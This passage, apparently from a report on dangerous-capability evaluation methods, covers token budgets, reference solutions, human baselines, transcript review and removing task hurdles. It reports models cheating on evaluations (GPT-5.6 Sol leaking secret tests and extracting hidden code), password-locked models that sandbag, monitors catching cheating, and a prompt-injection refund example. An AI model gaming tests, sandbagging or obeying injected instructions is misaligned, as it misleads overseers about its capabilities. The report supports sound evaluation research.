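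Irregular proposes choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost tends to fall as the budget grows, because more runs succeed, and to rise again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that will never succeed. AISI suggests looking for the budget where it is lowest. That is a sensible way to save money, but an inability argument may need a larger budget. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks with runs that cost $2, and 30% with runs that cost $10. The cost per success rises from $10 to $33, but an attacker whose target is among the extra 10% will still pay it. Cost per success is also undefined if every run fails.

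If the evaluator cannot match the actor's budget, the claim should cover only actors with budgets up to the one tested. AISI is working on ways to forecast results at high budgets from runs at lower ones. Until someone has validated such forecasts, scores that are still rising at the largest budget tested do not support an inability claim about an actor with a larger budget. Evaluators also have to publish the limits they set, and many do not. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that reported benchmark results and found that 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit, and 46% did not state how many answers the model could submit.

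## Checking that the task can be solved by those with the skill

A larger budget does not help a model if the task is broken. When a file is missing or the scorer has a bug, every model fails, and the scores look the same as they would if every model lacked the skill. Before concluding from a failure that a model lacks the skill, evaluators can run a known solution through the test and then give the test to people who have the skill that the threat task needs. The known solution should come first, because running it takes little effort and can reveal a broken task before evaluators pay experts to attempt it.

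### Running a known solution

The designer writes out a complete solution, runs it in the model's environment with the same harness, permissions, network access and limits, and submits the result to the same scorer. A solution that works on the designer's own computer may still fail in the model's environment. Suppose the solution includes a network scan that takes 12 minutes, and the harness stops every command after 10. The task is impossible for the model, but the designer will learn this only by running the solution in the harness.

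The solution should also proceed in the steps a model would take. A single script that does everything uses one turn, so running it would not reveal that the harness stops the model after 30 turns when the shortest step-by-step solution takes 35. The turn limit also has to allow for exploration, because the model does not know the answer in advance.

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as feasible only if a solution has been demonstrated. The benchmark measures whether coding agents cause harm, such as leaking passwords, during ordinary software work, rather than whether they have dangerous capabilities. To distinguish agents that avoided the harm from agents that could not do the work at all, it pairs each of its 212 tasks with a harmless "twin" that requires similar work.

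Before trying any model, Feng and colleagues carried out reference runs in fresh environments. They count a task as feasible only if one of these runs has shown a solution that the rules permit, and they don't count it as infeasible just because a weak agent fails. They block some tasks on purpose to see whether the agent stops, and for these they require a stated reason for the block and a demonstrated way of stopping safely. They treat an environment broken by accident as a construction defect, so nobody can later relabel the task as one where the agent was supposed to stop. A similar rule for dangerous-capability tests would prevent a developer from counting a broken task as one that was too hard for the model.

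Reference runs can test the scorer as well. For each task that an agent could complete safely, Feng and colleagues demonstrated a safe success, a harmful run and an unfinished run. They also checked that missing evidence left the result unresolved. This check matters for inability arguments because a scorer that cannot find the model's output should report an error, not a failure. In some cases the harness had removed an agent's output before grading, which would have made the agent seem unable to do the work to anyone who looked only at the scores. Feng and colleagues had to revise the task in these cases.

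A reference solution shows only that one approach can pass. The SWE-bench problems came with real repairs that passed the tests, yet many of those tests rejected other correct repairs. Graders who use a written rubric may also reject valid solutions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to design DNA sequences that evade the screening done by synthesis companies. Three language models marked the designs. The company's model, Beam, often used strategies that the rubric did not recognise and received little or no credit for them. Those marks may well be right, but a reference solution that uses a recognised strategy can't show whether they are. An expert has to judge whether the other strategies would have worked.

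### When experts fail the test

Someone who already has the answer can complete a task that no expert could solve unaided. The designer therefore also needs to know how well people with the right skill do when given only the instructions. If they often fail, the test either contains extraneous difficulty or requires more of the target skill than the threat does. In both cases, a model's failure is weak evidence about whether it could cause the harm.

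Experts do badly on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), one of the most widely used biological tests. It comes from SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks from AI, and covers the practical knowledge needed to troubleshoot virology experiments. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI reasoning in the sciences, reports that expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own sub-specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, outperforming 94% of the experts. The original test had 322 questions, and SecureBio issued a revised version with 279 in July 2026. According to Reflection AI, experts scored 21.1% on the revised questions that need no images. The experts' low scores are partly due to the marking, because each revised question lists four to ten statements and a single mistake loses all credit for the question.

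Models now score more than twice as high as the experts. SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, higher than any expert's score. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for the next flagship model. On the text-only part of the revised test, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, the highest of the 13 open models that Reflection AI compared. The 54% and 56.4% come from different sets of questions, so they do not show which model is better at virology.

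The share of dangerous models that the test would miss depends on the evaluator's threshold as well as on experts' scores, so the 22% of questions that experts answered correctly on average does not imply a miss rate of 78%. With a threshold of 10%, most of the experts might pass despite getting most questions wrong. With a threshold of 44%, about 94% of them would fail, judging by the comparison with o3. (This figure is approximate because SecureBio's experts often answer only some of the questions.) The evaluator therefore needs each expert's score as well as the average.

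A developer may even choose a threshold that guarantees many experts will fail. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test of finding and correcting errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI gave it to 19 scientists with PhDs and over a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and every model OpenAI tested did worse. About half of the scientists also scored below the median, so a model as capable as a typical scientist in this group would have had a roughly even chance of doing the same.

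Even a complete list of expert scores does not give the miss rate. The experts may not be able to do the threat task, and those who can may not need to answer such questions on paper, because in a laboratory they can run an experiment or ask a colleague. Evaluators could ask the same experts to carry out a safe laboratory task that closely resembles the threat task. Among the experts who succeed at it, the share who score below the test's threshold would be a miss rate for people.

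Evaluators need further evidence to apply results from people to models, because a model may find the test easier or harder than an equally capable person does. They can get this evidence by testing models whose usefulness they know from other sources, such as a model that has already helped people complete the safe laboratory task. If such models score far above the threshold, the test may have a low miss rate for models even though many experts fail it.

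Evaluators also can't use the human baseline from one set of questions for another. OpenAI reported that humans averaged 40% on 350 other virology questions from SecureBio, nearly twice the 22.1% that experts scored on the VCT.

### Running a human baseline

An evaluator who wants to find hurdles should recruit people who have done something close to the threat task. In the cyber template of Goemans and colleagues, these would be professionals with one to three years' experience who have found and exploited flaws in real systems. Famous experts may be skilled enough to get past a hurdle without noticing it. Regular players of hacking competitions are also a poor choice, because they are used to contrived puzzles and know what a flag looks like.

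*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a framework for comparing AI systems with people, recommends testing a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. That sample suits a claim about human-level ability, but most such adults would fail a hacking test for lack of skill, so their failures would not show whether the test has extraneous difficulty. The framework's advice to give people the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the model is more useful here.

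Testing people and models under unequal conditions can reverse the result of a comparison. Millière and Rathkopf recount a study in which people did better than language models at grammar in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

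Participants need time to practise with the tools on an unrelated exercise, since otherwise the baseline will measure how quickly they learn a new text editor. The evaluator should record how long the practice takes, because if skilled people need a whole day, the editor may make the task harder for the model too. In the test, participants should have as much time as the real actor would. When that is impractical, the evaluator can ask those who run out of time how they would have continued, though a plausible plan is weaker evidence than a finished attack.

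Pay also affects the results. A participant on a fixed fee earns more per hour by giving up early, whereas an attacker has a reason to persist. An hourly rate plus a bonus for success reduces this problem, but the evaluator should still ask everyone who fails whether they were stuck or just didn't want to continue.

Evaluators also have to decide whether participants may use AI, and enforce the rule. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with help from language models averaged 27.7% on the VCT, compared with 22.2% for experts. An expert who secretly consults a chatbot could therefore make the test look easier for people than it is. Recording participants' screens makes chatbot use harder to hide.

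The number of participants limits what a good result can show. Suppose eight skilled people attempt a task and six pass. The observed failure rate is 25%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 65%. If 30 out of 40 pass, the interval narrows to between 13% and 41%. Even if all eight pass, the true failure rate could be as high as 31% at the same confidence level, using a one-sided limit. If the true failure rate is f, then n people all pass with probability

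(1 − f)ⁿ.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of people with the skill would fail the task, 29 of them must attempt it and all succeed. If 10% would fail, the chance of 29 people all succeeding is just under 5%. On AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, where an attempt takes about 20 hours, this would require about 580 hours of expert work.

A much smaller sample is enough to discover a serious hurdle. If something in the task stops half of skilled people, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of three participants will run into it. A designer can therefore use two or three people to find faults early, and save the larger baseline for a test that will support an important claim. If eight people answer 50 questions each, the 400 results are not independent, because each person's answers are related to one another. An individual's score is also unreliable if they answer only a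 few questions. On SecureBio's test of rare biological knowledge, the pre-release GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. If a report calls them experts, it should name their fields. It should also describe the test conditions and any important differences from the model's test. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgment. Relying on expert judgment is reasonable when a full attempt would take months, but experts who only read a task may miss a hurdle they would find by attempting it.

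### Hurdles that stop models but not people

A task that skilled people solve easily may still contain an obstacle for models. METR's elicitation guidelines warn about tasks that depend on clock time, services that block visitors who behave like bots, and information that people used without noticing. A login code that expires after 30 seconds gives a person plenty of time, but a model waiting for a busy server may enter it too late on every attempt. The delay is extraneous if an attacker could type in the code himself.

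Information that people use without noticing is harder to detect. For example, if the invitation to human participants describes the task as a web-security exercise, they know where to begin, while the model may receive only a network address.

People are also good at recognising when not to take an instruction literally. In the virology test, the prompt told models to reply with "ANSWER: $LETTERS", where "$LETTERS" stood for the chosen options. Some models included the dollar sign in their replies, and the scoring software then treated a clear answer as missing. A person would be unlikely to make this mistake, and a reference solution typed by the designer would not contain it. Reflection AI fixed the problem by removing the dollar sign before scoring.

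Models may also refuse questions that experts answer. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but did better than the pre-release GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If refusals count as wrong answers, as they do in Reflection AI's scoring of the test, Opus 4 cannot score above 10%. The experts' median was no higher than 31%, so the model would look much less knowledgeable than they are. Its score would greatly understate how useful it would be to an attacker who could get past the refusals.

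Showing that a task can be solved does not rule out such problems either. Feng and colleagues had shown that every harmless twin could be completed, yet Claude Opus 4.8 completed 95.3% of them in all four runs with one harness and 83.5% with another. The cause of the gap is unclear, because the harnesses differ in several settings, including the longest reply they allow, and some failures may have been refusals. A person doing the same tasks by hand would not have encountered this gap.

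One inexpensive check is whether any model can complete an easy version of the task. Feng and colleagues tried each pair of tasks on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, and wanted it to complete the harmless twin. If it did not, they kept the pair only with a documented reason. A small model's success shows that at least one model can use the interface, though another may still have trouble with something like the dollar sign.

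Evaluators can also ask an expert to attempt the task through the model's harness, seeing only the text that the model would receive and sending only commands that the model could send. If the expert asks what kind of system this is, or tries to scroll up to a result that the harness has cut off, the evaluator has probably found something that earlier participants had and the model did not.

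## Reading transcripts to find why runs failed

A model may fail a task for unforeseen reasons even when an expert has solved it through the same harness. The score shows only that the model failed, so someone has to read the transcript to find out why.

Some causes of failure are obvious from the transcripts. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks. In about 30% of its attempts, one model did little except type variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that" into the tool for submitting flags. All of these attempts counted as failures in the success rate. Most failures are harder to interpret, so evaluators need a rule for deciding which ones are evidence that the model lacks the capability.

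### METR's three classes of failure

METR's March 2024 elicitation guidelines distinguish real failures from the spurious failures and tradeoffs described earlier. For example, if an agent submits its answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left, the failure is spurious, because a reminder in the prompt would help on almost any task. If it runs out of tokens because it checks every step so carefully, the failure is a tradeoff, because telling it to hurry might cause mistakes elsewhere. If it misunderstands a difficult technical concept, the failure is real, because there is no obvious fix.

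Failures caused by bugs in the task, the harness or the infrastructure are always spurious. Failures caused by an agent's bad habits are harder to classify, and METR offers three tests for whether they are spurious. An attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to spot and correct the mistake, a model such as GPT-4 should be able to learn to recognise it, and it should keep recurring, mostly in the same direction. For example, an agent that always assumes tasks are easier than they are probably has a habit that a little training would remove, whereas an agent that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens a plan will use has a real weakness.

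METR counts a failure as "real" even if better tools would prevent it, provided those tools would take a lot of work to build. The word can therefore mislead someone making an inability argument, because an attacker with more time may find a fix where the evaluators saw no easy one. Beth Barnes, METR's co-founder, said in Filan's interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that she knew of no systematic way to be confident that a model would not become much more capable with some untried trick. She would be more reassured if a model could not learn an indispensable skill, such as recognising that a strategy is not working, even after training on examples of it. But she expected that models given enough examples would usually do about as well as people, so evaluators may seldom get this reassurance.

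METR's procedure uses two sets of tasks. On the development set, evaluators read the failed runs, fix or work around every spurious failure, and try to reduce other failures by training the model or improving the harness. They can stop once they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. They then run the model on a separate test set. If they find a spurious failure, they can fix the problem and run the task again, correct the mistake by hand and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. Most other failures still count. Using separate sets makes it harder to tailor the harness to the test, and a much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluators have tailored the harness to the development tasks.

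An outside reviewer can check the work by reading the test transcripts, since every failed run should come with an explanation of what went wrong. METR also lists warning signs, such as a total score that drops when runs are excluded or repeated because of spurious failures, which should never happen. Another is an agent that often fails even easy tasks, which may indicate poor elicitation. Another check uses a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to underperform unless it is given a password. If the evaluators' methods work, the lock should not affect the final score.

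METR had not carried out a full evaluation in this way when it published the guidelines. It also had not tested whether the three classes are natural groups or whether failures in each class respond to fixes as expected. It calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The classes are still useful for organising a review, but a developer's report that most failures were real is a judgment by the people who read the transcripts, not a measurement.

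### Correcting the score

METR tried the method on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now far behind the frontier. In *Details about METR's preliminary evaluation of GPT-4o*, trained annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of these mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. The most common mistake was bad reasoning, in 43 runs. The agent had a bad plan in another 25 and submitted an answer too early in 18.

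Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its runs and, as with GPT-4o, 51% of its failures are spurious. Out of 100 runs, 30 are successes, about 36 are spurious failures and about 34 are other failures. If s is the success rate and f is the share of failures that are spurious, the evaluator can report three different scores:

| Treatment of spurious failures | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | s | 30% |
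| Drop those runs | s ÷ (1 − (1 − s)f) | 47% |
| Count them as successes | s + (1 − s)f | 66% |

Unless the evaluator reruns the spoiled attempts, a claim that the model lacks a capability should use the 66% success rate, which excludes them, rather than the 47%, which counts them as failures. With a danger threshold of 50%, the developer could claim safety at 47% but not at 66%. Even 66% may be too low, because excluding the spoiled attempts assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. If the harness tends to crash late in long runs, for instance, it may have cut off attempts in which the model was doing well.

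A score of 66% is probably too high, since a model that gets past one mistake can still make another. METR looked at ten failed runs in which GPT-4o had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. Its researchers went back to that point, sampled new actions until one did not contain the mistake, and let the run continue, repeating this if the mistake recurred. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. If the same share of all spurious failures could be turned into successes, the score in the example would be 44%. But with only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for that share is 12% to 74%, which gives a score between 34% and 56%. The experiment also corrected only one type of mistake. Three of the six runs that failed again did so because the agent kept repeating an action, which METR's guidelines list as spurious, so correcting that too might have led to more successes.

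Rerunning the affected tasks gives a better estimate than any of these formulas, but it takes more resources. An evaluator who can't rerun them can count spurious failures as successes and accept some false alarms. This score is still not a strict upper bound, because a determined attacker might also fix some of the failures the evaluator called real.

Evaluators can also leave out whole tasks. In November 2025, *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* reported that the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR's staff had read many failed runs by an earlier version and identified seven problematic tasks, which were ambiguous or required something the agent did not have. Excluding them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. The same exclusion raised GPT-5's time horizon by a similar proportion, about 28%, which would take it from 2 hours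 17 minutes to roughly 2 hours 55 minutes.

METR warns that this method is highly biased because its staff read only failed runs, so they would find tasks that were unfairly hard but not those that were too easy. In an inability argument this bias is on the safe side, since it tends to raise the estimate. The correction was also small compared with the uncertainty in the original estimate, which had a confidence interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% when METR updated its set of tasks in January 2026. That change was larger than the one from removing the seven tasks METR had found to be faulty.

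### When a model succeeds by cheating

Reading transcripts can also show that a model succeeded without solving the task itself. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a hacking benchmark on which agents found the exact flags in solutions posted online.

The largest effect of this kind on a published estimate may be the one that METR found for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR's evaluation of the model, Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same harness. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored these runs:

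| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. It instead based its conclusion that Sol could not fully automate AI research on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

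METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which makes sense if the aim is to measure what a model achieves within the rules. But in an inability argument, this has the same effect as counting a spurious failure. If a model takes a shortcut, the evaluator does not learn whether it could have done the task properly. The shortcut may even be evidence of a dangerous skill, since an intruder also has to find information that somebody tried to hide. The evaluator should close the loophole and run the task again. Until then, Sol's figure of 11.3 hours can't support a claim that the model is incapable of longer tasks.

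How METR treated cheating mattered less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting 14 cheating runs as failures lowered its time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. METR's estimate most favourable to the model, which counted cheating as success and left out the seven faulty tasks, was about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR still considered this far from concerning. A claim that a model lacks a capability is much more convincing if it holds even under assumptions this favourable to the model.

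Evaluators who want a low score could abuse the correction by dismissing successes as spurious. METR's guidelines therefore allow them to change and rerun a task the model passed only if there is a clear bug or if a new human baseline shows that the task has become significantly easier. To exclude a task because the model memorised the solution, they need specific evidence, such as long passages copied word for word, and not just an unusually high score.

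### Who reads the transcripts

Many of AISI's 6,390 transcripts were over 10,000 words long, so nobody could read them all closely. AISI's staff first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks, then looked for unusual patterns in simple counts. They learned from the transcripts' lengths how often one model had refused, and from counting its actions that it had used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Other counts showed that two reasoning models had barely used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to "high".

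Keyword searches can find refusals with standard wording, but they miss cases where a model gradually stops trying. Three models in the study tended to do this, for instance by declaring a task impossible or asking the user for help. AISI used a language model to label such messages, giving it one message at a time without any tool calls. AISI also checked only some of the transcripts and assumed the labels were accurate. The results therefore give only a rough idea of how common the problem was.

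Human readers do not always agree either. Kirgis and colleagues examined 50 tasks from τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests to an airline. They judged 25 of the tasks faulty, for example because the expected answer broke the airline's policy. A team at Amazon had already reviewed the same tasks and found 24 faulty. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, or 82%. If each team had flagged half the tasks at random, they would have agreed on about 50%.

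Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score is the share of tasks that a model solves on all five attempts. The increase comes almost entirely from dividing by fewer tasks. The models reliably solved about ten tasks on average both before and after the removal, so they had almost never reliably solved a faulty one. Nobody knows how they would have done on sound versions of the 25 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues also began their search with tasks that nearly all agents failed, which makes it more likely that they judged some difficult but fair tasks to be faulty.

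They then compared two language models' judgments with their own. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 tasks that the researchers considered faulty, along with 12 apparent false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25, along with 9 apparent false alarms. The models may have missed more faults than these counts show, because the researchers had seen an initial set of automated results before they checked each task by hand and may have overlooked the same faults.

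A reader that misses little but raises many false alarms is suitable for a first pass in an inability argument, as long as people check what it flags. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 in this way to look for cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's staff confirmed cheating in 14 of them. It had caught 95% of a set of known cases of cheating by other models, but it caught only 79% of a set of artificial examples of sandbagging.

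Automated readers are most reliable when the question is narrow. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, built one that sorts transcripts into four categories by whether and how the agent refused. It matched a researcher's labels on 99% of 400 samples. But refusals are relatively easy to recognise, and the result does not show that a model could explain equally well why a hacking attempt failed.

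Dubois and colleagues also list common errors that the reading model makes. It may start doing the task itself instead of judging the transcript, or refuse to analyse it. It may report something that is not there, lose track of details in the middle of a long transcript, or favour output from models similar to itself. Asking it to quote the relevant passage makes invented findings easier to catch, and splitting long transcripts into parts gives it less to keep track of. Evaluators should check its answers against human labels, including for transcripts it did not flag, since otherwise they can't tell how much it misses. If the question calls for judgment, they need several human raters, who ideally have not seen the model's answers. It is still unclear how many transcripts they need to label.

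### Finding the step that caused the failure

The most visible mistake in a transcript is often a consequence of an earlier one. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund is the most visible mistake, but it follows from the decision one step earlier. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that the best accuracy in identifying the responsible step is only about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs.

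The earliest suspicious step is not always the cause either. In a case from the Who&When benchmark that *DeFA* (2026) describes, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. Both *DeFA* and the benchmark's annotators place the decisive error at step 16. Agents can also recover from early mistakes, as *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found with failed tool calls. If a command is missing but the agent finds another way to do the same thing, the missing command probably did not cause the failure. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) therefore has a model reread the transcript several times, treating its first answer as untested. For each suspected mistake, the model must check whether a later step fixed it and whether an unbroken chain of causes leads from it to the failure.

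Some researchers test a suspected step by replacing it and letting the agent continue from there. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements leads to success. *HPFA* (2026) looks for the earliest step that could be corrected to make the run succeed. Both definitions can count a harmless step as the cause of failure, because an agent may succeed on a second try by luck. If the agent has a 20% chance of success from that point with either the original step or a replacement, at least one of five attempts will succeed 67% of the time. The evaluator should therefore also continue the run several times with the original step and compare the success rates.

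Finding the decisive step does not tell the evaluator whether the task contains a hurdle. Suppose an agent attacks the wrong service on a server because the harness cut off the part of a scan that listed the vulnerable one. A reader who looks only for the agent's mistakes will blame its choice of target and class the failure as real. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) encourages this by instructing its model reader to prefer the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but made an error. That is reasonable for someone who wants to improve the agent, but an evaluator looking for hurdles should also search for the first point at which the agent lacked something the real attacker would have had, such as the full scan output.

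Transcripts can suggest such a cause but rarely prove it. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first checking how often the suspected problem occurs in successful and failed runs. If truncated scans are just as common in successful runs, they are probably not what stops the agent. If they are more common in failed runs, that may only be because long runs fail more often and contain more scans. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against causal claims without an experiment, which here would mean rerunning the task and giving the agent the full output.

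## Removing one hurdle at a time

An evaluator can test whether a suspected hurdle causes failures by running a set of tasks twice, once with the hurdle and once without it, and keeping everything else the same. Rerunning a single task without the hurdle proves little, because the agent may succeed the second time by luck.

### A paired comparison

Suppose an evaluator suspects the encoded flags in a set of 40 hacking challenges. In the plain version of each challenge, the same flag sits in the same file without the encoding. The model, harness, instructions and limits do not change, and every run starts in a fresh environment so that the model can't reuse anything from its other attempt. The model solves 4 challenges with the encoding and 18 without it:

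| | Solved without encoding | Failed without encoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with encoding | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Failed with encoding | 15 | 21 | 36 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 40 |

The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the 16 challenges on which the two versions gave different results. If the encoding made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 1, in either direction, is

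2 × (1 + 16) ÷ 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.0005.

The encoding therefore almost certainly lowers this model's score. Without it, the success rate rises from 10% to 45%, a gain of 35 percentage points with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 19 to 51. With a danger threshold of 30%, the developer could claim that the model lacks the capability only if the evaluator left the encoding in.

The evaluator still has to ask whether the real attacker would face the encoding, because the result does not show that the encoding is extraneous.

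The result also doesn't explain why the model failed 21 challenges in both versions. It may lack the skill, or there may be another hurdle. The evaluator can't be sure that the encoding caused the failures in the 15 challenges that the model solved only without it, either. If the model had a 10% chance of solving each challenge with the encoding and a 45% chance without it, it would on average solve about 16 only without the encoding, 2 only with it and 2 both ways, which is close to the actual result. Running each challenge several times would show whether the encoding matters more in some than in others. The evaluator should then compare each challenge's average success rate with and without the encoding, because counting repeated runs as separate challenges makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

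Small experiments easily miss a hurdle's effect. To reach the usual 5% level, the test needs at least six challenges whose results differ between the two versions. With only five, p is about 0.06 even when all five favour the plain version. Finding no significant difference on ten challenges therefore doesn't show that the hurdle is harmless.

### Keeping the format and removing the skill

The evaluator can also run the reverse control, which keeps the format and makes the target skill trivial. In the hacking challenges, the login page could display the password, but the model would still have to find the encoded flag, decode it and submit it. If the model fails this version, the format alone can make it fail, so its failures on the real challenges are little evidence that it can't hack.

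The same control could help settle the dispute about letter-string analogies with a scrambled alphabet. A question such as "which letter comes two places after M in this alphabet?" keeps the scrambled alphabet but requires no analogy. A model that gets such questions wrong may be failing the analogies because it can't count positions.

Success on the control is less conclusive. A model that passes ten times out of ten could still have a true failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The format may also become more confusing when the task is harder. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) tested language models on the n-back task, which psychologists use to measure working memory. The participant compares each letter in a series with the one n places earlier. All the models were nearly perfect when n was 1, but the weakest group scored 20% or less when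 n was 2 or 3. The probabilities that one of the weak models assigned to possible answers suggested that it had misunderstood the instructions, even though the drop in scores looks like a memory limit. An evaluator who used the easiest version as a control would have concluded that the models understood the task.

### Hurdles that act together

Combining the paired comparison with the reverse control gives four versions of each challenge. The top row of this table repeats the results above, and the bottom row adds invented results for the control. Each figure is the number of challenges solved out of 40:

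| | Encoded flag | Plain flag |
|---|---|---|
| Real hacking required | 4 | 18 |
| Password displayed | 30 | 39 |

The model succeeds 39 times in the easiest version, so the rest of the setup is probably not badly broken. When the password is displayed, adding the encoding reduces the successes only from 39 to 30. If the encoding reduced successes by the same share when the model also had to hack, the model would solve about 14 of the encoded challenges, but it solves only 4. The encoding therefore hinders the model more when it also has to hack, perhaps because decoding uses up turns that the model needs for the attack. An evaluator who ran only the reverse control would have underestimated the encoding's effect.

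Two hurdles can also interact. Suppose a test allows a single attempt and hides error messages. If the evaluator allows more attempts, the model repeats the same mistake because the errors are still hidden. If the evaluator shows the errors but still allows one attempt, the model can't use them to try again. Removing either hurdle alone changes nothing, so the evaluator may conclude that both are harmless, even though the model would solve many more tasks if both were removed. The runs without feedback that McFadyen and colleagues studied may be an example of this interaction, since a larger token budget would have helped them little.

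The opposite pattern is also possible. If a test provides neither a manual nor internet access, restoring either one may be enough, because the model can find the manual online. An evaluator who starts from the unhindered version and adds back only one hurdle at a time will then see no drop in performance from either.

Testing every combination of five suspected hurdles on 40 tasks takes 32 versions and 1,280 runs. A plan with fewer runs is to test the original version, a version with every hurdle removed, five versions with one hurdle removed and five with one hurdle put back. These 12 versions show both kinds of interaction between two hurdles, though they can miss more complicated ones. An evaluator who only wants a score for an inability argument can skip most of them and use the version with every hurdle removed. The other versions show which hurdles the designer needs to fix.

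### A hurdle for one model may not be a hurdle for another

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared easier and harder ways of testing the same ability. They borrowed the idea from developmental psychology, where a young child may fail a test because she does not understand the question. They expected the harder tests to lower the scores of less capable models more, as happens with younger children.

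They tested 13 openly available models from five families, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. All were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training to follow instructions. The models faced four kinds of task, each with a more demanding and a less demanding method:

| Ability | More demanding method | Less demanding method | Interaction with model size |
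|---|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the answer | Compare probabilities of listed answers | z = 2.63, p = 0.009 |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | not significant |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Measure the word's probability directly | t = 7.65, p = 0.005 |
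| Recognising grammatical sentences | Say which of two sentences is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities | z = 2.00, p = 0.046 |

In a typical item for the second ability, the model has to work out the price of a coat that is $10 cheaper than a chair, given that the two cost $13 in total. The correct answer is $1.50, but $3 is tempting.

The last column reports tests of whether the gap between the two methods changes with model size. In three of the four cases, the gap was significantly smaller for larger models. The p-values show how clearly this pattern stands out from the noise. The z and t values behind them can't be compared directly with each other, and none of these numbers gives the size of the gap. Hu and Frank measured the gap in the log probability of the right word for the word task, and in log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) for the others.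 On the log odds scale, a rise in accuracy from 20% to 50% is a gap of about 1.4.

Guessing may explain part of the result for the two reasoning tasks. When the method compares only a right and a tempting answer, a model that knows nothing will be right about half the time, but it will almost never write the right answer unaided. That alone would produce a large gap for weak models. The word and grammar tasks are better evidence because guessing does not help with the word task and gives 50% under both methods on the grammar task. The interaction is clear for the word task (p = 0.005) but borderline for the grammar task.

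The pattern had exceptions. In the Pythia family, the gap stayed roughly flat as models grew, perhaps because those models had about a tenth as much training data as the others. On the coat-and-chair problems, larger models did not do better overall, because they strongly preferred the tempting answer. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. On digit patterns and word prediction, the ability appeared earlier with the less demanding method (p = 0.008 and p < 0.0001).

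Hu and Frank therefore suggest that the size at which an ability seems to emerge depends partly on how researchers test for it. This could mislead an evaluator who tracks a dangerous capability across successive models. The capability may grow steadily while a hurdle keeps every score near zero. Scores may then jump when a new model can clear the hurdle.

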